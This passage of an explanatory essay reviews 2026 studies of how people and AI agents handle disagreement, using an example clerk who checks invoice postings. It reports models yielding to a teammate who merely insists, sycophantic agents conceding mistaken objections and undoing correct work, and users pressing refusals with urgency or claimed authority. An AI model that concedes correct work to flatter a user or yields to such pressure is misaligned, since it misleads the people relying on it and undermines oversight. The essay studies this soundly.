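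Some objections to warmth were about scrutiny. One respondent didn't want encouragement that gave "a false sense of confidence about an idea". Others valued working without feeling judged, which might help a nervous new clerk admit that she doesn't understand a posting. Both views could be right, for different people or for the same person at different times.

People may also be more forgiving of an AI that admits its errors. One interviewee said that when an AI made a mistake and admitted it, "you're still a little frustrated, but it's okay". This could help people keep using a good agent after a visible failure, but it could also lead them to stop looking into the error too soon. For example, a clerk might accept an apology for one misread date and not ask which other invoices have the same format.

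Another interviewee predicted that people who get used to agreeable AI will expect the same from colleagues and may hear ordinary disagreement as rudeness. If he is right, an agreeable agent could make it harder for the clerk to raise its mistakes with her manager. Choudhuri and colleagues didn't test his prediction.

The survey's respondents all worked for one technology company, and only about a tenth of those invited replied. The survey also measured only stated preferences. People who say they want candour may still enjoy agreement when they get it, and may check less carefully afterwards.

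### How readily models give in

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested how 18 AI models respond when a teammate creates a problem, such as pushing for an unsafe shortcut, hiding a result or failing to mention an important fact. The models worked in small teams with other AI models and a scripted teammate, which created the problem in each test. The researchers scored a model only on tasks it could solve alone, so that a failure reflected its teamwork.

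The five flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic nearly always resisted unsafe shortcuts and reported misconduct. They were also fairly good at asking for a fact that a teammate hadn't thought to share, scoring from 74 to 94 out of 100. They did much worse when a teammate pressed for a larger share of a deal and threatened to leave. A model earned full marks for reaching the best deal for the team, half marks for holding firm without reaching it, and none for giving in.

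The five models averaged about 16 out of 100 on this test. Holding firm earned half marks, so they gave in at least two-thirds of the time. Greater general ability didn't reliably help, as models with nearly the same capability differed by up to 11 points in their overall teamwork score.

These results, which come from models interacting with scripted characters, show that a model can be firm about safety and still yield to a teammate who merely insists. They don't show that a supervisor can talk a model out of a correct answer, because arguing over a posting differs from bargaining over a deal. A designer who wants an agent to defend correct work would have to test that separately.

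If an agent gives in too easily, challenging it becomes easier but less useful. Suppose the clerk questions ten postings, six of which are wrong, and the agent concedes 95 per cent of the time when it is wrong and 90 per cent of the time when it is right. When it tells her, "You're right, I'll fix that," she should raise her estimate of the chance that the posting was wrong only from 60 to 61 per cent. The agent will also undo nearly all of the four correct postings.

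Another agent concedes just as often when it is wrong, but only 20 per cent of the time when it is right. Its agreement should raise her estimate from 60 to 88 per cent, and on average it will undo fewer than one of the correct postings. She may enjoy this agent less, because it sometimes answers her objection with an invoice that proves her wrong. A log of her challenges would look the same for both agents. The company would have to check how many of the changes were improvements to tell the agents apart.

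### Pushback in ordinary conversations

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest body of data on how people respond when an AI lets them down. It analyses 249,834 conversations on the Claude.ai website from 25 April to 9 May 2026. Researchers at Stanford University designed the analysis, and Anthropic ran it to protect users' privacy. The data cover only chats, not agents such as Claude Code.

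About half of the conversations (49.7 per cent) contained some friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress, from a vague request to a false statement. The friction began with the AI in 39 per cent of these conversations and with the user in 19 per cent. Both contributed in the other 42 per cent, typically because the AI misread an unclear request.

In 79 per cent of the conversations with friction, people took an active step, most often by correcting the misunderstanding or supplying what was missing. Only 1 or 2 per cent of users mainly rejected the AI's output. People tended to argue with the chatbot and revise its work instead of walking away, which is roughly what we would expect if they see it as a conversational partner. But the data contain no comparison with a less conversational system, so we can't tell whether the conversational manner caused this.

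When users challenged the AI's reasoning, the friction led to clarification, refinement or learning in 81.5 per cent of cases. When they corrected a factual error, it did so in 76.8 per cent. Rewording a request was less successful and led to confusion or delay in 19.8 per cent of cases.

We can't conclude that a challenge fixes the AI's error four times in five. People probably challenge an AI's reasoning mostly when they know the subject, which makes them more likely to get a good result anyway. An AI that gave in to a mistaken objection could also look productive, because the conversation would move on smoothly. If nobody noticed the AI's error, there may have been no friction to record.

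One group of users challenged refusals with urgency, emotional appeals or claims of authority, which was not a form of supervision. An agent that yields to all pushback would be easy to correct but also easy to misuse.

The classifications are uncertain because a language model made them. For each type of classification, the researchers compared the model's labels with their own on ten sample conversations. The labels matched 56 per cent of the time at first, and the researchers then revised the model's instructions until all the labels matched. Because they adjusted the instructions to fit those ten conversations, the final match doesn't show how accurate the labels were on the rest.

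The share of people who mostly used the AI's output unchanged fell from 21 per cent for trivial tasks to 13 per cent for high-stakes ones, such as contracts and regulatory filings. But people reworked the output less often in high-stakes tasks than in tasks one level below (52 per cent against 60), and more of them mainly asked for explanations (21 per cent against 11). Shao and colleagues worry that this shift may weaken oversight where it matters most.

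Asking for an explanation is a sensible first step for someone who can't rewrite a contract herself. But the explanation comes from the same AI and may persuade her even if the answer is wrong. The clerk will learn more about whether her agent is right by asking for the builder's invoice than by discussing the roof with it.
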